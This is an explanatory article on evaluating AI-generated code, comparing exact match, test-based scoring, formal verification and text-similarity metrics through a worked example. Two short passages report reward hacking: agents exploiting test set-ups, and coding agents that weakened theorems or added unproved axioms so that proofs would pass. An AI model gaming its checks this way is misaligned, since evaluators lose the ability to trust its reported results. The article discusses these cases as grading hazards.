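# How Code Written by AI from Plain-Language Descriptions Is Evaluated: Exact Match, Functional Correctness and Their Limits

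## What these systems do and how their output can be judged

Natural-language-to-code systems take a description of what a program should do, written in English or another human language, and write the program. The description may also include programming context, such as the first line of the function or a few expected results. Nearly all current systems run on large language models, which are neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text and source code to predict what comes next. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) expresses the task as a conditional probability P_θ(y | x), which a model with parameters θ assigns to each possible program y given a description x. The system normally draws one program from that distribution, so the same request can produce different code on two runs.

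Researchers mostly use benchmarks to study whether a program does what its description asked. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers, so different systems' scores can be compared. Each task usually comes with a reference solution, also called the gold solution, which is usually written by a person. Some scoring methods compare the text of the system's code with that reference. Others run the code against unit tests, which are small programs that run a piece of code on a given input and check the result. For example, a unit test for a function that adds up a list might call it on [1, 2, 3] and check that it returns 6.

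### Three sizes of task

At the small end the output is a single line. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *NL2Bash*, collected more than 9,000 pairs of an English sentence and a Bash command, Bash being a language in which people type instructions to a Linux computer. The average sentence has about 12 words and the average command about 8 words and symbols. One request is to display the five largest files in the current directory and its sub-directories. The collection has several commands for it, among them `du -a . | sort -rh | head -n5` and `find . -type f -printf '%s %p\n' | sort -rn | head -n5`. Both sort a list and keep the top five, and otherwise they have little text in common. (They don't do quite the same thing either. The first ranks directories along with files, and whoever wrote the request presumably wanted only files.)

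Database queries belong at this end too, but the system also needs to be given the layout of the database, with its tables and columns. For the question "how many customers live in Leeds?" it might write `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM customers WHERE city = 'Leeds'` in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. *Spider* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) contains 10,181 questions and 5,693 distinct queries over 200 databases. The databases in the test portion don't appear in the training portion, so a system can't rely on having learned one particular layout.

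The middle size is a single function, a named piece of code that takes inputs and returns a result. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used this format to measure Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. The model receives a signature (the function's name and inputs) and a docstring (a short description in plain English, often with an example or two), and must write the body. One task is to write `incr_list`, which returns a list with each element increased by 1. A correct body can be as short as `return [i + 1 for i in l]`. The paper's benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 such problems, with an average of 7.7 unit tests each. The team wrote the problems by hand because Codex had trained on a large share of the public code on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share projects, which already contained solutions to many existing exercises.

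The largest tasks are changes to an existing code base. The description is an issue, which is a bug report or feature request filed with a software project, and the system also gets the project's entire code. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of such tasks from 12 popular Python projects. On average, an issue is 195 words long and a code base has 438,000 lines in about 3,000 files. The system outputs a patch, a file that specifies which lines to remove and which to add. The reference patches change about 33 lines on average, so a good part of the task is finding the right place to edit.

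Current systems work on a large codebase in steps, rather than reading half a million lines and writing the answer in one go. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 133 studies, describes two designs. In one, the developer fixes the steps in advance: locate the fault, write the repair, check it. In the other, the language model acts as an agent and chooses its own next step, searching the code, opening and editing files, running tests, reading the error log and trying again. Many of the best systems mix the two. An agent can therefore test its work at length before submitting it, but a separate set of tests determines its grade.

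Those grading tests come from the project's own history. Programmers propose changes to a shared code base through pull requests, which the project's maintainers review and then merge or reject. Jimenez and colleagues started with about 90,000 pull requests and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They ran those tests before and after applying the human fix. They then discarded every task in which no test went from failing to passing, along with tasks that hit installation or runtime errors, which left 2,294 tasks.

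The human fix is the reference solution, called the gold patch in tasks of this size. A system's patch can differ from it but must pass two groups of tests. The first group failed before the human fix and passed after it, and checks that the issue is gone. The second passed both before and after, and checks that nothing else has broken. The agent works from the issue and the code and, as OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains, sees neither group. Tests used to grade a model's work that the model can't see while working are called hidden tests.

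### Two ways for a score to be wrong

Any score that sorts programs into right and wrong can count a wrong program as correct (a false acceptance) or a correct program as wrong (a false rejection).

Research on database queries encountered both problems early. *Seq2SQL* (2017) therefore uses two scores. One runs the query and compares its result with the expected result, so it can accept a query that answers a different question but happens to return the same thing. If every customer in the Leeds example does live in Leeds, a query that ignores the city and counts all customers gives the right number. The other score compares the text of the query with the reference, which avoids that accident but penalises correct queries that are worded differently. *Recent Advances in Text-to-SQL* (2022), a survey of the field, groups the common scores in the same way. It lists false positives (wrong queries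 accepted) as a weakness of scores that execute the query, and false negatives (correct queries rejected) as a weakness of scores that compare its text.

That division does not fully hold for code in general, because running code can also produce false rejections, as a very small example shows.

### One task, four answers

The task is "return the second largest distinct value in a list". For [5, 5, 3] the answer is 3, since the two fives count once. The reference solution has two lines of Python:

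```python
s = sorted(set(xs))
return s[-2] if len(s) > 1 else None
```

Here `xs` is the list, `set` removes duplicates, `sorted` puts the remaining values in ascending order, and `s[-2]` picks the second item from the end. If the list has fewer than two distinct values, the function returns `None`, Python's marker for "no value".

Now take four outputs that a system might produce. Output A is identical to the reference. Output B walks through the list once and keeps track of the two largest values so far:

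```python
best = second = None
for x in xs:
    if best is None or x > best:
        best, second = x, best
    elif x != best and (second is None or x > second):
        second = x
return second
```

This is correct, and it returns `None` in the same cases as the reference does. Output C copies the reference but drops `set`:

```python
s = sorted(xs)
return s[-2] if len(s) > 1 else None
```

On [1, 2, 3] it returns 2, as it should. On [5, 5, 3] the sorted list is [3, 5, 5], the second item from the end is 5, and the function returns 5 instead of 3. Output D is a single line:

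```python
return sorted(set(xs))[-2]
```

The code gives the right answer whenever there is one. On a one-item list, a case the description doesn't cover, there is no second item to pick, so Python stops with an error.

These outputs can be judged in four ways. Exact match accepts an output only if its text is identical to the reference. A weak test set checks that the code returns 2 for [1, 2, 3] and `None` for [4], as the reference does. A stronger set also checks that it returns 3 for [5, 5, 3]. Finally, a careful human reader can judge the output against the description alone.

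| Output | Exact match | Weak tests | Stronger tests | Human reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: identical | accepts | accepts | accepts | correct |
| B: correct loop | rejects (false rejection) | accepts | accepts | correct |
| C: drops `set` | rejects | accepts (false acceptance) | rejects | wrong |
| D: error on one item | rejects (false rejection) | rejects (false rejection) | rejects (false rejection) | correct, perhaps with a question about short lists |

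Exact match correctly rejects C, but only because it rejects everything that isn't a copy of the reference. A measure of textual similarity would do worse here, because it would score C, which is wrong but nearly identical to the reference, above B, which is correct but looks nothing like it. *Evaluation* (Fried, 2025), a lecture for a university course on neural code generation, uses a similar pair for the `incr_list` task. One output is wrong because it has a minus sign where the reference has a plus. The other is a correct four-line loop that shares little text with the reference.

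The extra test on [5, 5, 3] catches C. No extra test can rescue D. An output has to pass every test in the set, so each new test can only turn acceptances into rejections and never the reverse. Adding tests therefore works against false acceptances and does nothing for false rejections, which go away only if someone loosens or removes a test, or rewrites the description. (Nor do the stronger tests prove anything about the programs that pass. A program that merely stored the answers for those three lists would pass too.)

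D fails because of the test on [4], whose expected value, `None`, appears in the reference but not in the description. One can call the description underspecified, because it omits something that the tests require and that nobody could reasonably infer, or call the test overly strict, because it requires a detail of the reference that was not part of the task. The same problem occurs beyond toy examples, including in database queries. *Evaluating Cross-Domain Text-to-SQL Models and Benchmarks* (2023) notes that a question in ordinary language may have several readings and that the reference query tends to cover just one.

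The human column somewhat overstates how well people judge code, because it is based on a reader who thinks of duplicates. A hurried reader could easily accept C because it looks right.

### Who relies on the scores

AI laboratories publish coding scores when they release a model. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) has a table of six coding evaluations that compares the new model with an older OpenAI model and four models from Anthropic and Google. For some time, such tables almost always included SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that professional developers had screened. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls it "a standard metric reported in frontier model releases", though by then the company had stopped reporting it.

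The scores also feed into safety decisions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a policy for tracking whether its models have become capable enough to pose severe risks, and one capability it tracks is how far a model could speed up AI research. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the same release, describes an evaluation built on 41 real bugs from the company's own research experiments and compares the model's score with an indicative threshold for "High" capability. False rejections in such an evaluation would make a model look less capable than it is, and so perhaps safer, while false acceptances would make it look more capable. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, the arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy, and can affect research priorities.

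Buyers choosing between tools are a third audience, although it's harder to know how much weight they give to benchmark scores. Fortune (2025), covering the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, reported results on benchmarks "of interest to enterprise customers" and then discussed SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the SWE-bench type. The quoted phrase is a reporter's description and is weak evidence of how companies decide.

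Researchers depend on the scores more directly, since they very often support a claim that a new method works by showing that it raised a benchmark score. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025), written by 22 researchers, recommends choosing benchmarks and metrics that suit the study and validating model outputs against human judgment.

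### The kinds of evidence

Some of what is known about these scores comes from mathematical theory, which shows that no automatic check can settle every case. The rest is empirical. The oldest studies concern text scores, from exact match to looser measures of resemblance, and test them against execution and human opinion. Later work scores code by running it, chiefly with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k generated programs passes all the tests. Other researchers have examined the tests themselves, using stronger tests to find wrong code that earlier tests accepted and expert audits to find correct code that the tests rejected. Separate studies examine whether a model solved a task or had remembered or found the answer. Further evidence comes from reviews of the code by programmers or other language models, trials with programmers, and records from working use.

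## Why no automatic check can settle every case

Two programs are semantically equivalent if they give the same result on every possible input. Output B, the loop that keeps track of the two largest values, is equivalent to the reference solution in this sense (at least for lists of whole numbers), although the two have almost no text in common. A grader with a trustworthy reference would ideally accept exactly the programs that are equivalent to it. Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, give the definition for database queries. Queries q₁ and q₂ are equivalent if

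⟦q₁⟧_w = ⟦q₂⟧_w for every database w,

where ⟦q⟧_w is the result of running query q on database w. They add that no algorithm can decide this in general. The same is true of programs, and the reason is easier to see there.

### From halting to equivalence

The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops or runs forever. No algorithm gets this right every time, a result that goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936. If a function `halts(p, x)` always returned the right answer, one could write a program called `contrary` that takes a program p, calls `halts(p, p)`, then loops forever if the answer is "stops" and stops if the answer is "runs forever". When `contrary` is given its own text as input, either answer from `halts` is wrong, so no such function can exist.

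A perfect equivalence checker would solve the halting problem, so it can't exist either. To find out whether some program P stops on an input x, one would write two small functions and ask the checker to compare them:

```python
def f(n):
    P(x)        # ignore the outcome
    return 0

def g(n):
    return 0
```

If P stops on x, then f returns 0 for every n, just as g does, so the two are equivalent. If P runs forever, f never returns anything, and they aren't equivalent. The checker's answer would therefore show whether P stops. Benchmarks with easy tasks have the same problem, because g is already about as simple as a reference solution can be, and the difficulty comes from the submitted program, which could be any program.

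*Evaluating Cross-Domain Text-to-SQL Models and Benchmarks* also traces the difficulty of comparing queries to the halting problem. The argument is longer there because an ordinary SQL query always finishes. But one can write a query that returns a row only if the database contains a complete step-by-step record of a particular program running until it stops. That query is equivalent to an always-empty query if and only if the program never stops.

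This rules out a single procedure that is right about every pair of programs, but a checker could still handle many pairs and return no answer for the rest. If there are finitely many possible inputs and both programs are sure to stop, the checker could even try every input, though a function of two 64-bit integers has 2¹²⁸ of them, about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

### Lower and upper bounds

Since nobody can compute equivalence in general, graders use checks that stand in for it. Zhong and colleagues put them in order:

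exact match ⇒ semantic equivalence ⇒ agreement on a test suite ⇒ agreement on a single test

An arrow means that any program meeting the condition on its left also meets the one on its right. Programs with identical text behave identically. Programs that agree on every input agree on the inputs in the test suite, and programs that agree on the whole suite agree on any one test in it.

Exact match is therefore a lower bound on the share of programs equivalent to the reference, and agreement on tests is an upper bound. Suppose a system's output matches the reference exactly on 40% of tasks and passes the tests on 70%. Then between 40% and 70% of its programs are equivalent to their references. Adding tests can lower the upper bound, but not below the true share.

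Only literal exact match has this guarantee. Exact set match, a looser form that compares queries clause by clause, can accept a wrong query. The version used for Spider ignores which table a column belongs to, so a query that takes `name` from the wrong table can still match. Scores for textual resemblance do not fit into the order.

The four outputs for "return the second largest distinct value in a list" fit the order:

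| Output | Exact match | Equivalent to reference | Passes [1, 2, 3], [4] and [5, 5, 3] | Passes [1, 2, 3] | Correct by the description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: identical | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| B: correct loop | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| C: drops `set` | no | no | no | yes | no |
| D: error on one item | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Share accepted | 25% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 75% |

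Across the first four columns of answers, a "yes" never turns into a "no" from left to right, so the shares never fall, but the last column doesn't fit this pattern. Three of the four outputs do what the description asked, but the three tests together accept only two, so their "upper bound" of 50% is below the true figure of 75%.

### The two conditions

The order is based on comparing programs with the reference, so it measures correctness only if the reference is right and the description allows no other behaviour.

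Output D breaks the second condition because the description doesn't specify how to handle short lists, while the reference handles them in one particular way. When a description has several acceptable readings, exact match is still a lower bound on the share of acceptable outputs, because a copy of one acceptable answer is acceptable. Agreement on tests is no longer an upper bound, because an output can follow a different acceptable reading and fail the tests.

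A wrong reference does more damage. If the benchmark's author had written C by mistake and used it to generate the expected results, the expected result for [5, 5, 3] would be 5, and B would fail that test. A copy of C would pass every test and also count as an exact match, so exact match would no longer provide a lower bound either.

Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their test suites never reject a query equivalent to the reference but can reject an answer that a person would accept. In a database of basketball results, "team A won" and "team A scored more points" mean the same thing to anybody who knows the game. But a randomly generated database may contain a game that team A lost with the higher score, so the two queries return different results. Similarly, when a user asks who the oldest person is, the test suite can reject a list of names and ages with the oldest person at the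 top, even though a person would accept it.

The definition also implicitly assumes that a query has only one possible result on a given database. If two students tie for youngest, a query that sorts students by age and returns the first row may return either of them, so two equally good queries can return different results. *Evaluating Cross-Domain Text-to-SQL Models and Benchmarks* found that 21% to 24% of the reference queries in the development sets of three benchmarks could be affected by ties of this kind.

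### What tests can establish

A single failed test proves that a program differs from the reference on some input, but no number of passed tests can prove the program correct, because somebody can always write a wrong program that passes them all. Zhong and colleagues concede this about their own test suites. They had never seen a model produce a wrong query that passed, but they warned that this might change once researchers began to optimise for the score. Their warning is more relevant now that developers also use tests as rewards in training. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) notes that this can encourage agents to exploit the test set-up rather than implement the intended behaviour.

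Since no test set is complete, it helps to measure how good one is, usually by its coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests run. Low coverage is a clear warning, since a test can't reveal a fault in code it never runs. But even tests with full coverage can miss faults. In the running example, the tests on [1, 2, 3] and [4] run both lines of the reference and both outcomes of its `if`, and C still passes them.

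Mutation is more demanding. The tester plants small faults in the reference, one at a time, and checks whether at least one test fails for each. C is such a mutant, made by deleting `set`, and it exposes the gap in the two weak tests by passing them. Changing `s[-2]` to `s[1]`, which picks the second smallest value, creates another mutant that passes them. The test on [5, 5, 3] catches both mutants. But if the tester replaces `sorted` with `list`, so that the code no longer sorts, the mutant passes all three tests, because in the standard version of Python very small whole numbers happen to come out of a set in ascending order. On [8, 1] this mutant returns 8 instead of 1, so that input would make a useful fourth test.

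Zhong and colleagues built their test suites on this idea. For each reference query, they generated an average of 94 "neighbor queries", each with one small change, such as a number raised by one, a different column, a swapped comparison or a removed clause. For example, a query that selects people aged 34 or over has one neighbor that selects people over 34 and another that selects people aged 33 or over. To distinguish both from the original, a test database must include someone aged 34 and someone aged 33. The team then generated 1,000 random databases for each layout and kept those that distinguished a neighbor from its reference query when the databases already chosen had not. The databases that came with Spider missed about 5% of the neighbors, and the random ones brought this below 1%.

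Undecidability is again a problem when a neighbor query survives, meaning that no test database distinguished it from the reference. One reference selects groups where `COUNT(*) > 1`, and its surviving neighbor selects groups where `COUNT(*) != 1`. A group always has at least one row, so the two are equivalent and no database could separate them. Another reference selects dogs younger than the average age, and its surviving neighbor selects dogs no older than the average. Their results differ only if some dog is exactly the average age, and none of the random databases included one. Only the second survivor reveals a gap in the tests, but no general procedure can distinguish the two kinds of survivor.

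### Searching every small database

Formal methods analyze whole classes of inputs at once. For database queries, *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics* (2026) lists several equivalence checkers, including Cosette, U-semiring and VeriEQL. The older ones look for a proof that holds for databases of any size, which limits them to part of SQL. According to Zhong and colleagues, the representations they use couldn't express sorting or comparisons of decimal numbers.

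VeriEQL limits the size of the database instead. *SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) extended it to dates and text and used it to grade generated queries. The checker represents each table as at most K rows of unknown values and writes a formula that is true only if the two queries return different results. A program called a solver then searches for values that make the formula true. For example, if one query selects rows with `id > 1` and another selects rows with `id > 2`, the solver finds a counterexample even with K = 1, a table whose only row has id 2. If the solver shows that no such values exist, the queries agree on every database with up to K rows per table, but they may still differ on larger ones.

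The team searched for counterexamples, with K up to 5, to queries that ten systems had written for 1,533 questions from BIRD and that had passed its official test, which runs each query on one database. Accuracy fell by between 9.8 and 13.5 percentage points. The leading system dropped from 71.3% to 58.8% and from first place to third. Finding a counterexample took less than four seconds on average, so the method is practical. Queries that the checker didn't support or couldn't finish checking in time kept their pass, so the new score is also an upper bound, though a tighter one.

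Not all of the drop comes from errors by the systems. On 36 questions, all ten systems had passed the official test with queries that differed from the reference. Klopfenstein and colleagues examined these by hand and found that the reference was wrong in 31 and the question ambiguous in 3, which left 2 errors by the systems. A stricter test of agreement with the reference also penalises systems more for not repeating the reference's mistakes.

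### Requiring a proof with the code

Another approach does without a reference program. Somebody writes a formal specification, a statement in logic of what the result must satisfy, and the system has to supply code along with a proof that the code meets it. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark of classical algorithms, puts the contrast simply: a unit test checks a specific value, such as f(3) = 5, while a specification describes the behaviour for all valid inputs. For the second-largest task, a specification could require a result r such that

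r is in the list, and the list has some m > r such that every x in the list satisfies x ≤ r or x = m.

C fails this on [5, 5, 3] because it returns 5 and the list contains nothing larger. A proof for B would have to show that the loop meets the condition for every list with at least two distinct values.

Many of these benchmarks use Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs. This is consistent with the undecidability result because Lean only has to check each step of a proof it is given, which is routine. Finding a proof is hard, and failing to find one doesn't show that the code is wrong. The share of programs with a proof is therefore a lower bound on the share that meet their specifications, and in the early results it was very low.

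*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) contains 189 Lean tasks with descriptions, code, specifications and tests. OpenAI's o3, the best general-purpose model tested, wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks, as judged by tests, and acceptable specifications for 52.3%. With one attempt at each proof, it completed 4.9%. Yao, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification*, later gave their system the code and specification for each task and obtained proofs for all 189. Using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the full set cost about $80, or 42 cents a proof.

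*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) sets a harder task, using 161 of the 164 HumanEval problems. The model writes a specification from the English description and proves it equivalent to a hidden one written by a person. It then writes the code and proves that the code satisfies the hidden specification. In 2025 no system completed every step on more than one problem. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) tested newer agents with better tools and more time, and the best completed 59 problems.

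Whole code bases are still difficult to prove correct. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) turned 43 real software projects into Lean, with 2,705 specifications between them. The best agent wrote the code and proved every specification for 27 of the 43. It proved 87.3% of the individual specifications, but a project counts only if all its specifications are proved, since any unproved one could hide a bug.

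Grading proofs requires its own precautions. Yao and colleagues observed coding agents that finished a hard problem by weakening the theorem or adding an axiom, an assumption that Lean accepts without proof. Vero's grader therefore copies only the permitted parts of an agent's work into a clean project and rejects unapproved axioms. A valid proof can also accompany a program that is too slow to be useful. *P³* (2026) points out that Verina and AlgoVeri set no limit on running time, so agents sometimes satisfy the specification with algorithms whose running time grows exponentially with input size.

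### Whether the specification says what the person meant

A proof can show that code meets its specification, but not that the specification matches the English description, which has no formal meaning to reason about. Output D is provably correct if the specification covers only lists with at least two distinct values, but provably wrong if it also requires `None` for shorter lists. Both proofs would be sound, but neither would help determine what the person who asked for the second largest value wanted.

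Even carefully written specifications often contain errors. Thakur and colleagues wrote CLEVER's specifications by hand, spending about 25 minutes writing each one and 15 reviewing it, partly because automatically generated specifications in an earlier benchmark were so loose that a program that always returned zero could satisfy them. Sosso and colleagues still judged 80 of the 161 to be wrong, and Thakur and colleagues accepted all 80 findings. A common mistake was to write "P and Q" instead of "if P then Q". For example, "if the list is non-empty, the result is its maximum" is a sensible requirement, but no program can meet "the list is non-empty and the result is its maximum", because the list may be empty.

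On 34 problems, Claude produced code with a complete, machine-checked proof that it met the specification, but the specification itself was wrong. Vero lets an agent submit a formal proof that a specification is impossible to satisfy, and the curators then repair that specification. Ye, Lou and colleagues acknowledge that this can't detect a specification that is satisfiable but wrong, so people still have to read every specification.

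CLEVER's comparison with a hidden specification is an attempt to automate that reading, and it depends on the same two conditions as any other comparison with a reference. It can succeed even if no program satisfies either specification, because the two then accept the same set of programs, namely none. Sosso and colleagues found two such cases. They also found 13 problems where the hidden specification was sound but the description allowed another reading. On those problems, the agents' specifications never matched the hidden one. Most of the differences concerned which inputs count as valid, as with D.

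They tried to get around this by asking Claude to write down every defensible reading of the description for each problem where its previous attempt had not matched the hidden specification. The hidden specification was sound in 24 of these problems. Claude wrote up to four candidates for each, and in 9 problems it could prove that one of them was equivalent to the hidden specification.

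## Scores that compare generated code with a reference text

For most of the 2010s, researchers graded generated code by comparing its text with a reference solution. For most purposes, they now run the code instead, but some of the older scores are still used, and many published results rely on them.

### Why the field began with text

Researchers treated code generation as a kind of translation. *Neural Machine Translation for Code Generation* (KC and Morrison, 2023) surveys systems that turned English into Python much as other systems turned English into German. Training raised the probability of each symbol in the reference, given the symbols before it. It was natural to grade the output against a reference too, and translation research already had a popular score for this, BLEU.

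The early datasets suited comparison with a reference text because most of their outputs are short or follow a fixed pattern, so a good system had some chance of reproducing the reference exactly. Django (2015) pairs single lines from a Python web framework with English descriptions. In Hearthstone (2016), the input is the text on a card from the game of that name, and the output is the Python class that implements the card in a simulator. CoNaLa (2018) pairs requests with short Python snippets from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers.

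CONCODE (2018) was larger, with 100,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples. The system receives the documentation of a Java method, along with the names and types of the other members of its class, and writes the method. *Benchmarks and Metrics for Evaluations of Code Generation* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2024) lists CONCODE as a benchmark without tests. A method taken out of its project often can't run, because it calls code that the dataset doesn't include. CodeXGLUE (2021), a collection of code tasks from Microsoft, included CONCODE and kept the text-based scoring.

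Running the code also had practical drawbacks. *CodeBERTScore* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2023) points out that people have to write tests by hand for each task, and that generated code may be harmful, so it has to run in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from the rest of the computer. *CodeBLEU* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2020) notes that each programming language also needs its own compiler and set-up.

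### Exact match and its tidied forms

On a benchmark of N tasks, a system's exact-match score is

EM = (number of outputs identical to their reference) / N

For "return the second largest distinct value in a list", output A gets 1, and B, C and D get 0.

Taken literally, the rule rejects a program over one extra space, so graders often remove comments and spacing from both texts first, or run both through the same formatter. A more thorough method is to parse each program into an abstract syntax tree, which records how its parts nest inside each other, and rename the variables in order of appearance before comparing the trees. Each of these steps needs care. In Python, for example, indentation determines whether a line belongs to a loop, so stripping it out makes a version of B that returns from inside the loop identical to one that returns after the loop.

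Exact set match is a tidied form for database queries. Yu and colleagues defined it for Spider, and Zhong and colleagues describe it as still the official score there in 2020. The grader splits a query into clauses, such as SELECT (which columns to return) and WHERE (which rows to use), breaks each clause into parts and compares the parts as sets. Take these two clauses:

```sql
SELECT avg(col1), min(col1), max(col2)
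SELECT avg(col1), max(col2), min(col1)
```

Both become the set {(avg, min, col1), (max, col2)}, so they match. A query counts as correct only if all its clauses match.

In *ETM*, Ascoli, Kandikonda and Choi (2024) present a score that parses the generated and reference queries into trees and applies 26 rules for rewriting equivalent forms before comparing them. Some of the rules depend on the layout of the database. For example, `COUNT(dog_id)` counts the rows that have a dog_id, while `COUNT(*)` counts all rows, so the two are interchangeable only if the layout guarantees that dog_id is never empty.

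Such rules are easy to get slightly wrong. One of the 26, which the paper lists without any condition, treats these two queries as equivalent:

```sql
SELECT name FROM dogs WHERE breed IN (SELECT breed FROM dogs WHERE age < 2)
SELECT name FROM dogs WHERE age < 2
```

The paper states it with placeholders instead of dogs and breeds. If a kennel has a one-year-old beagle and a nine-year-old beagle, the first query returns both and the second returns only the younger one. The rule is safe only when no value in the column repeats.

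### Edit similarity

The other text scores give partial credit. Edit similarity starts from the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other. Naik (2024), in *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness*, gives the usual formula:

edit similarity = 1 − distance / (length of the longer text)

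Naik counts characters. One can also count tokens, the smallest meaningful pieces of code, such as a name, a number, a bracket or an operator, and that makes the running example short enough to do by hand. With the line break counted as a token and indentation ignored, the reference has 25 tokens:

`s` `=` `sorted` `(` `set` `(` `xs` `)` `)` *line break* `return` `s` `[` `-` `2` `]` `if` `len` `(` `s` `)` `>` `1` `else` `None`

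Output C, the wrong program, lacks `set` and one pair of brackets. Its distance is 3 and its similarity is 1 − 3/25 = 0.88.

Output B, the correct loop, has 52 tokens. The best alignment keeps only five of the reference's tokens: an equals sign, `xs`, a line break and a pair of brackets. Replacing the other 20 and inserting 27 more gives a distance of 47. The similarity is 1 − 47/52, or about 0.10.

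### BLEU

BLEU dates from 2002 and was made for machine translation. It is based on n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. For each n from 1 to 4, one computes a precision:

pₙ = (n-grams in the output that also occur in the reference) / (n-grams in the output)

The count in the numerator is clipped, meaning that an n-gram is counted at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. B contains four equals signs and the reference contains one, so only one is counted. Without clipping, an output consisting only of equals signs would have a perfect p₁.

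Precision alone would favour very short outputs, since it is easy to be right about three tokens. BLEU therefore includes a brevity penalty, BP. If the output has c tokens and the reference r, BP is 1 when c > r and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise. With the usual equal weights, the score is

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

All 22 of C's tokens occur in the reference, as do all 21 of its pairs, 18 of its 20 triples and 15 of its 19 runs of four. C is slightly shorter than the reference, so BP is e^(1 − 25/22), or 0.87. The result is 0.87 × (1 × 1 × 0.90 × 0.79)^(1/4) ≈ 0.80.

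For B, 9 of 52 tokens, 1 of 51 pairs and none of the triples count. A single zero makes the product zero, so this correct program has a BLEU score of 0. BLEU originally pooled the counts over a whole test set, where zeros are rare. People who apply it to single programs usually add a small constant to avoid zeros, which would raise B's score slightly above 0.

### ChrF

ChrF (2015) compares runs of characters instead of tokens, so it penalizes small differences in names less. If the reference has `counts` and the output has `count`, BLEU treats them as unrelated tokens, but ChrF gives partial credit because all four character pairs in `count` are among the five in `counts`.

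The score combines precision P, the share of the output's character n-grams that occur in the reference, with recall R, the share of the reference's that occur in the output:

ChrF = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

The number β sets how much recall matters relative to precision. Paul and colleagues give 1 as a common choice. The figures below use β = 1, exclude spaces and line breaks, and average P and R over n from 1 to 6. They include one extra program, a copy of the reference with the variable `s` renamed `v`.

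| Output | Does what was asked? | Exact match | Token edit similarity | BLEU | ChrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: identical | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A with `s` renamed `v` | yes | 0 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| B: correct loop | yes | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.15 |
| C: drops `set` | no | 0 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| D: one line | yes, by the description | 0 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

B scores low, as expected for a different algorithm. The renamed copy's scores are more worrying, because renaming doesn't change what the program does. It ties with C, the wrong program, on edit similarity and scores lower on BLEU and ChrF, so no cut-off on any of these three scores would accept the renamed copy and reject C.

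### CodeBLEU

Ren and colleagues designed CodeBLEU to address such problems. It is a weighted sum of four parts:

CodeBLEU = α × BLEU + β × weighted match + γ × tree match + δ × data-flow match

The weighted match applies the BLEU calculation to single tokens only and counts each of the language's keywords (such as `return` or `if`) five times as much as any other token. This weighting doesn't catch the error in C, because `set` isn't a keyword. Every token in C is also in the reference, so C loses points only to the brevity penalty and scores 0.87. B scores 0.20.

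For the tree match, the grader parses both programs into syntax trees, removes the leaves, which hold the names, and lists all the sub-trees. The score is the number of sub-trees in the output that match the reference, divided by the number in the reference. Because the names are removed, renaming a variable doesn't change this score.

The data-flow match compares where each variable gets its value in the output and in the reference. The grader draws an arrow from one variable to another whenever the second takes its value from the first, renames the variables `var_0`, `var_1` and so on, and computes the share of the reference's arrows that the output reproduces. In one of the paper's examples, the reference calculates an average and returns `y`, while the output returns `x`. The output scores 95.47 out of 100 on BLEU and 100 on the tree match, but its data flow differs from the reference's.

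A Java example in the paper shows the full calculation. The output has a wrong type conversion, an undeclared variable, `0.0` in place of `0` and a missing closing brace. BLEU is 75.43 and the weighted match is 74.91. The output matches 13 of 21 sub-trees (61.90) and 2 of 3 data-flow items (66.67). With each of these four scores weighted 0.25, CodeBLEU is 69.73. This is lower than BLEU, as Ren and colleagues intended, but the output still scores about 70 out of 100 even though it wouldn't compile.

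In another example, the output is correct and differs from the reference only in the name of a local variable. The tree and data-flow matches are both 100, which raises CodeBLEU more than 12 points above BLEU.

Ren and colleagues recommend weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 because these brought the score closer to programmers' ratings in their experiments. With those weights, the code that wouldn't compile scores about 66 instead of 70. Two papers that report "CodeBLEU" may therefore be reporting different quantities.

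The data-flow part also misses some errors, because it records where a value comes from but not which operation the program applies to it. If the generated code has a minus sign where the reference has a plus, the data-flow graph stays the same. A correct program that uses a different algorithm will usually differ from the reference in both its syntax tree and its data flow.

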